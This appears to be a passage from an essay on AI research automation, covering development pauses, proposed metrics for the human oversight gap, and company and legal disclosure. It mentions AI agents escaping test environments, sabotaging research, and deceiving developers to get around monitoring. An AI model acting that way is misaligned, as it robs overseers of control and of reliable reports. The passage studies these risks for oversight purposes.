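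Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. But if every company promises to pause only after the others have, they can all continue indefinitely without breaking their word. For a pause to begin, one company has to stop first, or a government has to make them all stop together.

A company also has good reasons not to wait. If its agents are escaping from its test environments, stopping them makes the company safer whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz argued for a rule of this kind, requiring any laboratory that can't pass safety tests to halt frontier training until it can, though before the Hugging Face incident he had thought a general slowdown premature. A company that stops on its own also produces knowledge. People outside OpenAI learned how easily its computing would move to other models only because the company imposed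 restrictions and published the result.

One company's pause evidently doesn't stop its competitors. In August, while OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic could fairly reply that the security failure was OpenAI's, but its decision is also evidence for its own argument that one company's pause mostly changes who is ahead. Pausing alone makes sense when the danger is inside one laboratory, but it can do little to slow the whole field.

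Some lawmakers think the companies could manage a joint pause without a treaty. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to immediately agree on a framework for pacing, and to work together until progress on safety had overtaken the race for capability. One obstacle, which Penington mentioned when he signed the staff statement, is that competitors who agree to limit their output may be breaking antitrust law.

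### The oversight gap

People need to know when to call a pause, however many participants it has. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for tracking the automation of AI research and people's control over it. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking results for errors. The oversight gap is the shortfall between the oversight the process needs and the oversight it gets, so it is partly a gap in understanding.

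Automation can change both how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. Research needs more oversight when agents make more mistakes, produce more work or make decisions with larger consequences, and less when they are more reliable. The amount it gets depends partly on capacity, meaning the expertise, time and tools people have for oversight. But a company can have capacity and not use it. If agents save an engineer ten hours a week and the engineer spends them all on new experiments, capacity has gone up, but the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight given has probably widened.

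The gap also doesn't have to widen just because people understand fewer of the details. Chan and colleagues compare AI with programming languages. Programmers today seldom read the instructions that the processor executes, yet they can write more complicated programs than programmers could in the 1950s, and those programs behave roughly as intended. Programmers trust compilers, which translate programs into those instructions, because compiler bugs are rare and compilers don't try to hide them. Whether AI agents will deserve the same trust is an open question.

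| How people would collect the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; whether monitors catch agents told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; how much less computing the same performance needs each year |
| Surveys | Staff views on how AI helps them; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; faults in AI's work, sorted by how closely people had checked it; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
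| Records of the organisation | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing; the share of research spending that goes on computing; lists of what AI may do |

No single metric is reliable. Computing's share of spending rises when agents replace researchers, but also when chips become more expensive. Headcount may not fall until very late, even if agents do most of the work. Most of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened. By Amdahl's law, handing over the last human task could greatly speed up research while hardly changing the metrics.

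### Decisions, permissions and time

The metric that comes closest to measuring who decides is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run, how to divide computing between teams and whether to release a model. For each decision, people would record what AI had contributed, such as proposing the options, analysing the data, drafting the memo or making a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also record how crucial its contribution was and how they had checked it. OpenAI's count of the tokens that agents write about planning does not capture this information. The survey answers would still be subjective, and researchers may not like to admit that they followed the model's suggestion. Chan and colleagues propose adding the questions to the form that people already sign before a training run, which would make the survey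 harder to skip.

A permission list records what AI systems may do and how much human review each action needs. It might allow agents to edit experimental code freely, require one person's approval for changes to production code, and forbid agents to start a large training run. Companies already make these choices when they set up agents' access to their systems, so the extra work is mostly writing them down in one place. The list would also be a small obstacle to drift, because someone would have to change an entry before agents could do more. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who describes a stage of AI adoption at which "most agents are kicked off by Claude" and places Anthropic one step short of it. A permission list would record that step as a new, dated entry allowing agents to start other agents without asking.

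But formal permission may differ from practice. The engineer who approves a thousand changes unread would still be listed as having approved every one. A record of how researchers spend their time could expose this. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to sort the activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing their output. If that engineer spent only three minutes a day reviewing, it would be clear that the approvals weren't real oversight. The software can't detect whether someone with a page open is thinking about it, or whether someone out for a walk is solving a research problem. Employees may also object to a program that watches their screens all day.

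The metrics are most useful in combination. Suppose a laboratory makes 50 high-stakes decisions every six months. People adopt an AI recommendation without significant changes in 10 of them in the first half of the year, and in 40 in the second half. On its own, this might be good news, since people should rely more on AI as it improves. The laboratory also checks a random sample of the analyses its agents produce, and the share with serious faults has risen from 4% to 12%. That might be harmless too, if agents have been taking on harder, exploratory work that nobody acts on yet.

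Together, the figures suggest that people are relying more on AI while its work gets worse. If the analyses behind the decisions are as faulty as those in the sample, the expected number of decisions that rest on a seriously faulty analysis rises twelvefold, from 0.4 (4% of 10) to 4.8 (12% of 40). If the fault rate had instead fallen to 1%, the number would have stayed at 0.4 despite the fourfold increase in reliance. A manager who saw only the survey could not tell which of these had happened.

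### What companies publish and what laws require

OpenAI now publishes how long its agents run, what researchers spend on them, how many experiments each researcher runs, how often agents succeed, and how often people have to step in. It has also published one chart of how computing moved between classes of model. Anthropic has published Claude's share of its code, success rates by difficulty of task, test results, and its staff's estimates of their productivity. Both companies report tests for misaligned behaviour when they release a model. These figures partly cover several of the 14 metrics, mostly those based on experiments and staff surveys.

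Neither company's main account of its progress includes figures on AI's part in high-stakes decisions, a list of what agents may do without approval, or a breakdown of researchers' time. OpenAI offers only a general statement that people still make the main decisions. This is consistent with the view of Chan and colleagues, who expect companies to share good test results willingly because these help with marketing and recruitment, but rate data on high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it reveals strategy. They therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for such data, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry.

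Outsiders also need a way to check the numbers, since a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much it has automated. In November OpenAI described the first phase of a scheme in which four outside organisations, including METR, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with this access could verify a permission list or a fault rate. But they are there at OpenAI's invitation, and the scheme covers only OpenAI.

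The law requires much less. California's act requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. They must also report when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This roughly matches the metric on real attempts at subversion. The EU's act requires some disclosure of the computing used for the models it covers.

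OpenAI believes that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that the company wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. For now, a company in California or Europe can let AI choose its research projects without having to tell anyone what share of those choices people still make.
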